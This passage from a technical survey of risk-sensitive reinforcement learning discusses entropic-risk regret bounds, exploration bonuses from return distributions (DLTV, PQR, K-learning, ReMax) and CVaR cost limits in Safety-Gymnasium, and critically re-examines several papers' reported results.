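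The exponent |β|H/2 comes from multiplying the standard error of the estimated failure probability p by the sensitivity of the entropic value to p. After n tries, the standard error is about √(p/n), which is e^(−|β|H/2)/√n when p is about e^(−|β|H). A small error in p changes the entropic value by about e^(|β|H)/(2|β|) times that error. The resulting error in the entropic value is about e^(|β|H/2)/(2|β|√n). The factor e^(|β|H/2) resembles √(1/α) for CVaR, with e^(−|β|H) in place of the tail probability α.

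### A smaller bonus later in the episode

The gap between the two bounds was very large. In *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) traced it to the proof and the exploration bonus.

The earlier proof tracked the error in the value V backwards through the episode. Each step could multiply the error by e^(|β|H), so H steps could multiply it by e^(|β|H²), which is about 7 × 10^86 in the running example. The new proof tracks the error in W instead. Under the exponential Bellman equation, each step multiplies this error by only exp(βr). For a risk-seeking learner with β = 0.5, this factor is at most 1.65 per step and about 22,000 over 20 steps. For a risk-averse learner, the factor is at most 1, and an exponential factor appears only at the end, when the proof converts the error back into units of reward.

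The earlier bonus also ignored how much of the episode was left. At step h, only H − h + 1 rewards remain, so W must lie between 1 and e^(β(H−h+1)), and no estimate of it needs a correction larger than this range. The new bonus is therefore

c |e^(β(H−h+1)) − 1| √(SL/n)

Fei and colleagues call it "doubly decaying" because it shrinks both as the number of visits grows and from one step of the episode to the next. The table gives the factor in front of the square root for H = 20, leaving out c.

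| Step | β = 0.5, old | β = 0.5, new | β = −0.5, old | β = −0.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,025 | 22,025 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 22,025 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 22,025 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The old bonus was about 34,000 times too large at the last step for the risk-seeking learner. The two bonuses hardly differ for the risk-averse learner, so most of its improvement seems to come from the new proof. In the first-step example, the risk-averse learner tries an action 22,000 times under either bonus.

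The revised algorithm, RSVI2, has a regret of at most order

((e^(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H)) × √(H⁴S²AK)

for both signs of β. The exponent is now proportional to H instead of H², although it is still twice the exponent in the lower bound.

### Optimism about the return distribution

Liang and Luo reach the same upper bound with a different algorithm, RODI-MF, which stores a return distribution for each state and action. It mixes the next states' return distributions in the proportions observed so far, shifts the mixture by the reward, and makes it optimistic in the same way as CVaR-MDP, with a margin proportional to √(S/n). It then picks the action with the highest entropic value.

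Storing exact distributions soon becomes impossible, because the number of possible returns can grow by a factor of S with every step. With ten states and 20 steps, the starting distribution could need 10^19 entries. Liang and Luo therefore compress each distribution to two outcomes, zero and the highest possible return, with probabilities that preserve the entropic value. At β = −0.5, a guaranteed return of 10 becomes a 99.3% chance of 20 and a 0.7% chance of 0. The mean rises from 10 to 19.9, but W stays at 0.0067.

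The compressed distribution contains a single number, so the learner is in effect storing W again. Liang and Luo also prove that another of their algorithms, RODI-MB, chooses the same policies as a version that stores no distributions. For entropic risk, the return distribution helps with designing the optimism and proving the bound, but the learner does not need to store it.

Liang and Luo also found an error in the 2020 lower-bound proof by Fei and colleagues. The bandit argument gives a bound in terms of √(K log K). Fei and colleagues replaced this with √(T log T), which is larger by at least √H, and the inequality they cited does not justify that step. Correcting the error lowers the bound by a factor of about √H, or 4.5 for H = 20. The corrected formula still contains the exponential factor (e^(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|, which the bandit argument supports, although Liang and Luo write that the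 corrected bound no longer reflects the exponential influence of risk and episode length.

Their own lower bound replaces the bandit with a tree of states. The learner has to leave the starting state at the right step, reach the right leaf and take the right action there to get a slightly better chance of reward. With so many combinations to search, the bound also grows with the numbers of states and actions:

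(1/(72√6)) × ((e^(βH/6) − 1)/β) × √(SAT)

This result covers only positive β and requires a minimum number of episodes that grows exponentially with βH. With six states, two actions, 21 steps and β = 0.5, that minimum is about 22,600.

The next table compares the exponential factors at H = 20, where b = |β|. The full bounds also differ in their powers of H, S and A.

| Bound | Sign of β | Factor | b = 0.5 | b → 0 |
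|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, RSVI | both | (e^(3bH²) − 1)/(bH²) | 2 × 10^258 | 3 |
| Upper, RSVI2 and RODI-MF | both | (e^(bH) − 1)/b | 44,051 | 20 |
| Lower, 2020, corrected | both | (e^(bH/2) − 1)/b | 295 | 10 |
| Lower, Liang and Luo | positive | (e^(bH/6) − 1)/b | 8.6 | 3.3 |

Liang and Luo's lower bound is tighter, as they claim, in its dependence on S and A and in its risk-neutral limit, but its exponent is only a third of the earlier bound's. Ignoring constants, at b = 0.5 their bound exceeds the corrected bound only if SA is greater than about 59 log K, which is roughly 800 after a million episodes.

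### When to stop and name a policy

In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, Essakine and Vernade (2026) study how many episodes an algorithm needs before it can stop and name a policy whose entropic value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Mortensen and Talebi (2025) had studied a similar problem with a simulator that can sample any state and action on request. Their lower bound grows as e^(|β|H) and their upper bound as e^(2|β|H). In the running example, these factors are about 22,000 and 485 million. Essakine and Vernade note that a simple conversion of the best regret bounds also gives e^(2|β|H) for a learner that has to play whole episodes.

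They attribute the extra factor to loose estimates of the error in W, and the rare failure shows how an estimate can be loose. A bonus of 1/√n, which depends only on the range of outcomes, takes 485 million tries to fall below one in 22,000. The standard error of the failure's observed frequency, √(p/n), falls to that level after only 22,000 tries. A bonus that accounts for the small variance can therefore shrink much sooner.

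Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, derives its bonuses from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily two probability distributions can be told apart from samples. These bonuses depend on the variance of W when they are applied to it. A stopping rule checks after each episode whether the algorithm has enough data. Essakine and Vernade designed a new stopping rule that uses the tighter estimates.

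For small ε, they prove that some problems require a number of episodes of order

(SAH/ε²) × e^(|β|G) × log(1/δ)

where G is the largest total reward that any policy could collect in one episode. The number of episodes that Entropic-BPI needs matches this up to logarithms and, for a seeking learner, a factor of e^(2β). The lower bound covers both signs. It uses the same kind of tree as Liang and Luo's, but makes success rare for a seeking learner and failure rare for an averse one.

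Like regret, this count of episodes does not measure the losses that the learner suffers before it stops.

### Worst cases and ordinary problems

G can be much smaller than H. If an episode lasts 20 steps but gives a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, then G = 1. At |β| = 0.5, the exponential factor is then e^(0.5), or about 1.65, instead of 22,000. The factor becomes large when the range of possible returns is large relative to 1/|β|, which long episodes alone don't imply.

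In the running example, that scale implies extreme preferences. At β = −0.5, a coin flip between 0 and 20 has an entropic value of only 1.39. Liang and Luo recommend choosing |β| of order 1/H, which gives the mean and variance of the return comparable weight, because the mean is at most H and the variance at most of order H². At β = −0.05, the coin flip is worth 7.6, and the factor in the upper bound is 34, compared with 20 for a neutral learner. A much smaller |β| of 1/H² would keep the earlier bound of Fei and colleagues manageable, but they objected to that choice in 2021 because it "defeats the very purpose" of a risk-sensitive objective. With H = 20, the coin flip would then be worth 9.9, almost the same as its mean.

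Even with a large |β|, many problems are easier than the worst case. If an action fails one time in ten rather than one in 22,000, about 100 tries are enough to distinguish it from an action that fails twice as often. According to Essakine and Vernade's summary, Hu and Leung (2023) derived a regret bound that adapts to the problem. On one class of problems, it matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

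But the learner doesn't know in advance whether its problem is easy. Suppose one action has paid 20 every time so far and another is known to always pay 19. At β = −0.5, an undiscovered failure with a probability of one in 22,000 would make the second action better. The learner needs about 66,000 tries without a failure to rule this out with 95% confidence. An optimistic learner keeps taking the first action and has no regret if the failure doesn't exist, but an algorithm that must guarantee its choice cannot stop until it has made those tries.

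## Exploring by favouring the upper part of the return distribution

Some learners seek risk temporarily in order to explore, while still aiming for the highest average return. This risk-neutral goal distinguishes them from an entropic learner with a positive β, whose objective rewards risk, and from the work of Keramati and colleagues, who used optimism to reach a risk-averse goal. A distributional learner already stores the upper quantiles of each action's return, so it can favour actions whose upper quantiles are high without counting visits or training a density model.

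### Asking for higher quantiles

Dabney and colleagues make an implicit quantile network seek or avoid risk by changing the quantile levels τ they feed into it. To value an action, the learner draws 32 levels uniformly between 0 and 1, passes each through a distortion function, and averages the returns at the resulting levels. For CVaR, the function multiplies each level by α.

The risk-seeking version in the six-game test replaces each draw τ with Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + 1.5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A draw of 0.5 becomes 0.93, and a draw of 0.1 becomes 0.59. For the gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and −4 otherwise, only draws below 0.0027 now give −4, so the gamble's value rises from 1.4 to 1.98. Changing 1.5 to −1.5 would instead lower the value to −1.52.

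The network trains on undistorted quantile levels, so it learns the whole distribution. But the distorted values determine both the action taken in the game and the next action assumed in the Bellman update, and the distortion never fades. The algorithm therefore optimises for a risk-seeking policy throughout training, while Dabney and colleagues scored it on average return. This mismatch may partly explain why it did worse than the risk-neutral version on three of the six games.

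### A bonus that fades

Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, let the preference for high returns fade during training. Their algorithm, DLTV (decaying left truncated variance), builds on QR-DQN, which stores N quantiles θ₁ to θ_N for each action. At step t it does the following:

1. It averages each action's quantiles to get the mean return.
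2. It measures the spread of the upper half, σ₊² = (1/2N) Σ (θᵢ − θ_{N/2})², summing from the median upwards.
3. It adds c_t σ₊ to the mean, where c_t = c√(log t / t), and takes the action with the highest sum. It takes no random actions.
4. It updates the quantiles as QR-DQN does, using the same rule to select the next action. The update target contains no bonus, so the learned means are not inflated directly.

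With c = 50, the value in their Atari experiments, the weight c_t is about 1.5 after 10,000 steps and 0.19 after a million.

The second step ignores the lower half because only the upper half is evidence that an action might be better than it looks. The gamble's variance of 3.24 comes entirely from its rare loss, so its σ₊ is 0. Its mirror image, which returns −2 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise, has the same variance but a σ₊ of 1.34.

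Mavrin and colleagues tested this choice on a bandit with skewed rewards, where the upper-half bonus did much better than one based on the whole variance. That result is hard to explain from the set-up they describe. The best arm has a long lower tail and the others have long upper tails, so once the estimates are accurate, σ₊ is about 0.27 for the best arm and 1.57 for the rest. The upper-half bonus should then favour the wrong arms, while the whole variance is the same for every arm. Mavrin and colleagues may have swapped the two kinds of arm in their description.

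### When the spread is only noise

Suppose one action always gives a return of 1 and another gives −4 or 6 with equal probability, so both have a mean of 1. After the learner tries the second action n times, the standard error of its estimated mean is 5/√n, which is 0.5 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 10,000. This error reflects the learner's ignorance and shrinks with more data, but the spread of the returns doesn't, so σ₊ stays at 5.

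A learner that adds σ₊ at full weight values the coin at 6 and the sure payment at 1. It would still choose the coin if the sure payment were 5, losing 4 per episode on average for as long as it runs. Mavrin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten arms, where the best arm had a standard deviation of 1 and the others 5. A learner with a constant bonus kept choosing the noisy arms, and letting the bonus decay considerably improved its results. DLTV also did much worse with a constant weight in the Atari game *Venture*.

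But c_t depends on the total number of steps, not on how often the learner has tried a particular action. Suppose the sure action gives a reward of 2, so the coin's mean reward is lower by 1. With c = 50 and accurate estimates, DLTV flips the coin until c_t falls below 0.2, which takes about 850,000 steps. A bonus of twice the standard error would fall below 1 after 100 flips. By the time c_t is low enough for DLTV to stop flipping the coin, it is also low for any action DLTV has neglected.

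Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, call this a "one-sided tendency on risk". Their example is a row of five states where the learner starts in the middle and receives a reward only at the ends. The left end gives about 10. The right end gives about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, for a mean of 9. Some actions do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 8.1 for going left and 7.29 for going right, but σ₊ is nearly 0 on the left and about 3.2 on the right. At their setting of c = 50, even a learner with perfect estimates would go right for about half a million steps, far longer than the experiment's 20,000.

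Cho and colleagues also varied the noise at the right end while keeping its mean at 9. The table gives the number of steps on which each learner took the best action.

| Payoffs at the right end | QR-DQN, ε-greedy | DLTV | DLTV, random bonus | PQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 12,293 | 9,997 | 14,344 | 14,546 |
| 5 or 13 | 12,108 | 9,251 | 15,507 | 15,142 |
| 1 or 17 | 11,619 | 7,257 | 13,404 | 14,354 |

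DLTV did worse as the noise grew, and always did worse than an ε-greedy learner. The fourth column is the most informative because its learner differs from DLTV only in multiplying the bonus by a random number from a standard normal distribution, which turns the bonus into a penalty about half the time. This learner uses the same spread and schedule as DLTV but no longer gets stuck.

Favouring high but noisy returns can be useful when other learners cause the noise. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) combines the upper-half spread with a distortion towards high quantiles to help learners discover risky forms of cooperation. Both bonuses fade during training, so the final policies should be unbiased.

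### Drawing the attitude to risk at random

PQR (perturbed quantile regression), Cho and colleagues' own algorithm, draws a new attitude to risk at every step:

1. It sets Δ_t = Δ₀/t^1.001, which limits how far the attitude can depart from neutral.
2. It draws N random shares that add up to 1, with most of the total on a small number of quantiles.
3. It starts from equal weights on all quantiles and moves them towards the random shares by an amount that depends on Δ_t. It sets any negative weight to zero and rescales the rest.
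4. It takes the action with the highest weighted average of its quantiles.
5. It updates the distribution without these weights, although they do determine the next action in the update.

If both actions have a mean of 1, the random weights favour the coin's 6 half the time and its −4 half the time, so PQR chooses each action equally often. If the sure action returns 2, PQR chooses the coin only when the 6 gets more than 60% of the weight. This becomes impossible once Δ_t falls to 0.2, after about 2,500 steps with the Δ₀ of 500 that Cho and colleagues used in the five-state test. Part of PQR's advantage over DLTV here comes from its faster schedule.

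Some of PQR's draws are pessimistic, and these may help too. Markowitz (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, reports that moderately pessimistic objectives increased exploration because they kept the learner working on situations it handled badly. In simulated robot tasks, these objectives also reduced costs and improved total reward without cost limits.

Cho and colleagues prove that the learned averages converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy if the sum of all Δ_t is finite. The distortion can change an action's value by at most Δ_t, and discounting shrinks the effect of past errors, so the total error shrinks to zero. The exponent 1.001 only just satisfies the condition, while DLTV's √(log t / t) does not. They compared five schedules on *Pong*, and only PQR's reliably reached the maximum score. The always-optimistic versions learned quickly at first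 but levelled off below the maximum.

The theorem assumes exact updates for every state and action, so it does not show that PQR will visit the states and actions it needs. Like DLTV, PQR does not separate noise from ignorance. If early bad luck puts all of an action's estimated quantiles below those of another action, no set of weights can rank the first action higher. Cho and colleagues count excluding inferior actions this way as an advantage, but the learner may exclude a good action by mistake.

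### Atari averages that depend on one or two games

Mavrin and colleagues ran DLTV on 49 Atari games, with three runs of 40 million frames per game. They reported an average gain of 483% over QR-DQN in cumulative reward during training. Cho and colleagues traced most of this gain to *Venture*, where it was about 22,700%. The mean gain over the other 48 games was about 20%.

PQR's reported advantage over QR-DQN also comes almost entirely from two games. Cho and colleagues tested PQR on 55 games for 50 million frames, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. PQR averaged 1,121% and QR-DQN 559%. They describe the difference as a 562% gain, although it is 562 percentage points. In *Video Pinball*, the human player scored only slightly more than random play, so the scale greatly magnifies ordinary differences between algorithms. The raw scores for that game convert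 to 31,844% for PQR and 6,247% for QR-DQN, which accounts for about 465 of the 562 points. *Berzerk* accounts for another 99, and gains and losses in the other 53 games roughly cancel out.

The *Berzerk* score was also fragile, falling from 137,873 to 2,707 under sticky actions. In this test, the game repeats the learner's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising moves.

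The medians are better evidence than the averages. Without sticky actions, PQR's median was 124%, against 118% for QR-DQN, and PQR scored higher in 39 of the 55 games. With sticky actions, the medians were 123% and 93%. So the randomised criterion probably helps, though much less than the averages suggest. All the scores for other algorithms came from published benchmarks.

### Optimistic training and cautious driving

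Mavrin and colleagues also tested DLTV in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car received a small reward for progress and −1 for each infraction, such as a collision or driving in the wrong lane. DLTV approached the best safety reward about twice as fast as QR-DQN. Both agents earned these rewards during training, so DLTV probably committed fewer infractions in that period, but Mavrin and colleagues did not count infractions separately.

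After training, they used the learned distribution to define two policies, which they tested over 1,000 episodes. One policy chose the action with the highest mean, and the other chose the action with the highest 0.1-quantile. The counts below are calculated from the distances they report between infractions.

| | Highest mean | Highest 0.1-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 98.7 km | 104.7 km |
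| Wrong-lane infractions | 73 | 23 |
| Collisions with static objects | 28 | 0 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6 | 2 |
| Collisions with cars | 64 | 150 |
| Average impact with a car | 1,079 | 497 |

Under the quantile policy, total collisions rose from about 98 to 152 because collisions with cars more than doubled, although each was milder. Mavrin and colleagues still conclude that the policy is safer on almost every measure. The learned distributions are also based on the assumption that the car will go on maximising the mean, with a small bonus, after its next action. QR-DQN had the same mismatch in the guarded maze when it applied CVaR only after training.

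### How accurate are the learned distributions?

An exploration bonus based on learned quantiles can be no better than the quantiles. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced DLTV's measure of spread with a more accurate variance estimate and reports more efficient exploration on three Atari games. More recent evidence suggests that learned return distributions can be badly wrong even after training. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) audited QR-DQN, C51 and implicit quantile networks, mainly on simplified Atari games, by comparing their learned distributions with the returns from 9.6 million simulated continuations from 2,450 states. Among the 2% of states where the learned distributions implied the strongest risk trade-offs, the returns refuted 66% to 84% of those trade-offs.

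The audit did not test exploration, but its result matters for any learner that favours actions with the largest estimated spread, because the learner will tend to select actions whose spread is overestimated. Some of that error may come from a lack of data, which exploration could provide. However, the audited agents had already trained for millions of steps, so more data does not reliably remove the error.

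*Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how an implicit quantile network learns its quantiles and reports better scores on most of the nine Atari games tested. It uses distortion to make control more cautious, so its experiments do not test risk-seeking exploration either.

### Seeking risk only in beliefs

The coin causes trouble because DLTV seeks risk in the returns. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, proposes K-learning, which seeks risk only in the learner's beliefs about the environment. Suppose the learner does not know an action's mean reward μ but has a probability distribution over its possible values. K-learning applies the entropic formula to that distribution:

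(1/β) log E[exp(βμ)], with β positive

If the belief is normal with mean r̄ and variance σ², this equals r̄ + βσ²/2, where σ² measures the learner's uncertainty. For the coin, σ² is about 25/n after n flips, so at β = 1 the bonus is 12.5/n, which is 0.5 after 25 flips and about 0.001 after 10,000. The bonus shrinks even though the coin stays equally noisy, so the noise no longer attracts the learner.

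With many states, K-learning adds this kind of bonus to each reward and solves a Bellman equation, which carries it back to earlier states, as in CVaR-MDP. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βK), where K is the action's resulting value, so β controls both the bonus and the randomness of the choice. If β stayed at 1, a learner that had learned that the coin's mean was 1 would still choose it over a sure 2 about 27% of the time, compared with about once in 22,000 choices at β = 10. O'Donoghue therefore optimises β to minimise regret or changes it on a schedule.

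With a suitable β, the regret is of order

L^(3/2) √(SAT)

up to logarithms, for episodes of L steps, S states, A actions and T steps in total. This is a Bayesian regret, an average over environments drawn from the learner's initial beliefs. Unlike the bounds for a learner with an entropic objective, it contains no factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The goal here is the average return, so the learner does not have to measure rare returns accurately just because an exponential magnifies them.

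In large environments, the difficulty is estimating σ². *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) adapts the approach to policy optimisation, but still needs an estimate of the learner's epistemic uncertainty. This can be estimated from disagreement between several learners, as in the method of Clements and colleagues. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* also does this, but its learners approximate return distributions in different formats.

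### Valuing the best of several tries

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) obtains exploration without a bonus. Its objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the value of the best action the learner would get if it sampled M actions from that policy, averaged over the learner's beliefs about what the actions are worth.

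In their first example, exactly one of two actions is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The learner thinks the second action is the good one with probability 0.75. With M = 1, it should always choose the second action. With M = 2, choosing the second action twice succeeds with probability 0.75, but choosing it with probability p on each try succeeds with probability

0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25 × (1 − p²)

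This reaches its maximum of 0.8125 at p = 0.75. With M = 5, the best p falls to about 0.57. The optimal policy divides its tries more evenly as the objective allows more of them.

Under ReMax, how often the policy tries an action also depends on how much that action might be worth. In another example, one action is certainly worth 2, while the other is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At M = 2, the best policy tries the uncertain action 31% of the time. If that action could be worth at most 2, the policy would never try it, because it could not improve on the first action.

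ReMax takes the maximum over the actions' average values, so the coin's noise doesn't raise its value once the learner knows its mean. The noise would raise it if the maximum were over actual returns, because the better of two coin flips averages 3.5 while the sure payment stays at 1. Similar objectives for training language models usually involve fixed, verifiable rewards.

In bandit tests with ten actions and 1,000 rounds, ReMax's regret, averaged over 256 runs, was comparable to that of Thompson sampling and a standard optimistic algorithm. Nishimori and colleagues claim no advantage over either. They do not prove a regret bound, but they say follow-up work has proved one for M = 2.

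RePPO is a version of the policy-gradient algorithm PPO built for larger problems. A learner usually can't return to the same state to try several actions, so RePPO calculates the best of M from its critic's estimates, and it allows fractional values of M. It treats changes in the critic's estimates during training as samples of uncertainty, rather than modelling uncertainty explicitly. These changes can come from the training process as well as from ignorance about the environment.

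ReMax slows convergence even when the learner knows every action's value. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^M, where p is the probability of choosing the better action. At p = 0.99, the slope with respect to p is 1 for M = 1, about 0.48 for M = 1.2 and 0.02 for M = 2, so a larger M leaves the policy random for longer. On simplified Atari games, RePPO did better than PPO with a bonus for randomness, and values of M between 1.2 and 1.4 worked best. In Craftax, a larger open-ended game, RePPO was competitive with a tuned PPO. Slower convergence could account for some of this success even if RePPO estimates uncertainty poorly.

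## CVaR cost limits in Safety-Gymnasium and the violations during training

In Mavrin and colleagues' driving test, an infraction took one point off the car's reward, so the car could make up for it by progressing far enough along the road. Constrained reinforcement learning instead gives the learner a separate cost at each step, alongside the reward. The learner has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost of each episode below a fixed limit, called the cost budget. Researchers can therefore measure the harm a learner does during training separately from the reward it earns.

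### Rewards, costs and a budget

Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks that Ji and colleagues published in 2023, is the most widely used benchmark for this kind of learner. In its PointGoal1 task, a simple robot must reach a goal without touching static obstacles. The robot's lidar measures the distance to nearby objects. It earns reward for moving closer to the goal and a fixed bonus for reaching it. Each step in which it hits an obstacle or stands in a hazard zone adds 1 to the cost. In PointButton1, the robot must press the right button out of several. This task is harder because some obstacles move and pressing a wrong button also adds 1 to the cost.

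The usual cost budget is 25 per episode. McCarthy and colleagues use 10, with episodes of at most 400 steps. Any positive budget permits some harm, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the budget should be zero if a cost represents a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person.

Most methods apply the budget to the average cost. Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 8 in every episode, while an erratic policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 80 in the tenth. Both average 8, so both satisfy a budget of 10. Under CVaR at α = 0.25, the steady policy still has a value of 8, but the worst quarter of the erratic policy's episodes averages 0.1 × 80/0.25 = 32. A CVaR limit of 10 at this level also ensures that no more than a quarter of episodes exceed 10. If more did, every episode in the worst quarter would exceed 10, and their average would break the limit.

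### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues described in 2023, enforces a CVaR limit of this kind. It extends soft actor-critic, in which an actor network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each state, and the learner draws its action from that distribution. Critics estimate the return that follows. The objective includes a bonus for randomness, so the learner keeps varying its actions. The learner also stores past steps and can learn from them repeatedly, even when a different policy chose the actions.

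WCSAC adds a critic for costs, an implicit quantile network that estimates the CVaR of future costs. The actor maximises

Q_R(s,a) − λ (CVaR_α(s,a) − c)

where Q_R is the estimated return from rewards, CVaR_α the estimated tail cost and c the budget. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated tail cost is above the budget and falls, though never below zero, while it is below. It acts as a price. Suppose an action would add 3 to the reward and 4 to the tail cost. At λ = 0.5 the extra cost counts for 2, so the action is worth taking, but at λ = 1 it is not.

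The weight on costs takes time to adjust. McCarthy and colleagues start it at 0 in their maze, so the learner begins by ignoring costs. WCSAC also estimates the tail cost from the current state onwards and doesn't track the costs so far, so it lacks the running budget that a learner generally needs to find the best policy under CVaR.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, point out a theoretical gap in methods that price the risk of the total return. Nobody had shown that solving the priced problem also solves the original constrained one. They avoid this gap by applying CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. If C is the cost of one step and t a trial threshold, the learner treats

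t + (1/α)(C − t)⁺

as the cost of that step. For any fixed t this is an ordinary constrained problem, which standard algorithms can handle, and the learner adjusts t as it goes. Lee and colleagues prove that pricing the constraints then gives exactly the right answer, provided that for a range of thresholds around the best one, some policy satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.

However, the worst steps may not belong to the worst episodes. With 400 steps per episode and costs of 0 or 1, the steady and the erratic policy both incur a cost on 2% of all steps. Ignoring discounting, the per-step CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 for both. A per-step limit therefore doesn't distinguish between them and in this case amounts to a stricter limit on the average cost. It is more useful when the size of the cost varies from step to step.

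### Optimism about rewards and costs

McCarthy and colleagues built ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic) on top of WCSAC. ORAC updates the actor and critics in the same way but chooses different actions while collecting data. At each step it does the following:

1. It averages the estimates of two reward critics and adds a multiple of the standard deviation between them, which gives an optimistic estimate of the reward.
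2. It compares several cost critics, which start from different random weights. For each quantile, it takes their average and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. The CVaR of these lowered quantiles is an optimistic estimate of the tail cost.
3. It replaces the price λ with max(λ − (c − optimistic tail cost), 0), which makes costs count for less if the optimistic estimate is within the budget and for more if it is not.
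4. It calculates which small change to the actor's mean action would most increase the optimistic reward minus the priced optimistic cost. It shifts the mean in that direction and draws the action from a normal distribution with the original spread.

Suppose the budget is 5 and two cost critics estimate the tail cost of an unfamiliar route at 4 and 8. Their average is 6, which is over the budget. Their standard deviation is 2, and ORAC subtracts twice that in the maze, so its optimistic estimate is 2, which is 3 under the budget. If λ is 2, the adjusted weight on cost is max(2 − 3, 0) = 0, and the learner ignores cost when deciding how to explore. If both critics had estimated 8, the optimistic estimate would also be 8, the weight would rise to 5, and the learner would steer away from the route. Like the algorithm of Clements and colleagues, ORAC uses disagreement between critics as a measure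 of ignorance and the spread of the quantiles as a measure of risk.

In McCarthy and colleagues' formula, the shift in step 4 starts at four standard deviations of the policy's noise and falls linearly to zero over training, so early on the learner takes actions that its current policy would almost never choose. Step 3 subtracts an amount of cost from the weight on cost, so measuring the same task's costs in different units would change the exploration.

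Unlike CVaR-MDP, ORAC does not include optimism in its update targets, so its optimism does not spread to earlier states. An unfamiliar region can attract the learner from a distance only if the critics' estimates also differ for the actions that lead there.

### The safe route in a maze with costs

McCarthy and colleagues adapted the guarded maze by turning the guard's penalty into a cost. The short route has a cost of 2 if no guard is present and 20 if one is, while the long route always has a cost of 4. With a cost limit of 5 and α = 0.05, only the long route is acceptable. For comparison, they trained a soft actor-critic that limits the average cost. The table gives the share of ten training runs that ended with a policy using the long route.

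| Guard probability | Average cost of short route | CVaR of short route | Average-cost learner | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.7 | 20 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 20 | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The average-cost learner always chose the short route, which is the correct choice under its limit. ORAC found the long route in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20. If the two methods were equally likely to find the long route, a result at least this favourable to ORAC would occur about 0.3% of the time.

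McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC needed fewer steps, but they count every failed run as 500,000 steps. At a guard probability of 0.15, WCSAC averaged 308,000 steps and ORAC 230,000. WCSAC's six successful runs must have averaged about 180,000, which is faster than ORAC. At 0.10, the successful runs averaged about 250,000 steps for WCSAC and 204,000 for ORAC. ORAC's success rate is therefore better evidence in its favor than its step count.

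In early experiments, learners got stuck in the upper right corner and did not explore the long route enough, so McCarthy and colleagues added a reward of 1 in that corner to encourage them. The comparison between the methods is still informative, but the 100% and 80% figures do not show how often ORAC would find the route without the added reward.

McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC fails because it overestimates the cost of the long route. This differs from the failure that Greenberg and colleagues described, in which the update used only the worst episodes and all of those tied. WCSAC's critics learn from every stored step, including those of successful episodes. The explanation is plausible because such an overestimate would not correct itself, but McCarthy and colleagues do not report the critics' estimates. WCSAC may instead settle on the short route first, because the weight on cost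 starts at 0, and stop visiting the long one before the guard's cost matters. A rarer guard would take longer to discover, which would fit the higher failure rate at 0.10.

### Smaller differences in Safety-Gymnasium

McCarthy and colleagues had to change WCSAC for Safety-Gymnasium because the original version exceeded the budget of 10 at α = 0.5, with a CVaR cost of 14.3 in PointGoal1 and 25.8 in PointButton1. They replaced its tail estimate with one by Kim and colleagues (2024), which uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's trial threshold. This lowered the costs to 9.0 and 13.0. In the maze, the new version never found the long route, so they kept the original there. The "WCSAC" results for Safety-Gymnasium and the maze therefore come from different algorithms.

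The table shows the results with the modified version, which ORAC also uses here. McCarthy and colleagues trained each learner in ten runs of 5 million steps and tested it over 100 episodes per run. The CVaR cost uses the same level α as training.

| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 CVaR cost | PointButton1 reward | PointButton1 CVaR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |
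| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.4 ± 2.8 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

ORAC's average CVaR cost is within the budget in three of the four cases, one of them at exactly 10.0. WCSAC's is within the budget in only one. The spreads overlap in every comparison. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's reward of 11.2 in the last row significantly higher than WCSAC's 10.1. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs, the standard error of that 1.1 difference is about 1.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ORAC also exceeded the cost limit by more than WCSAC in that case.

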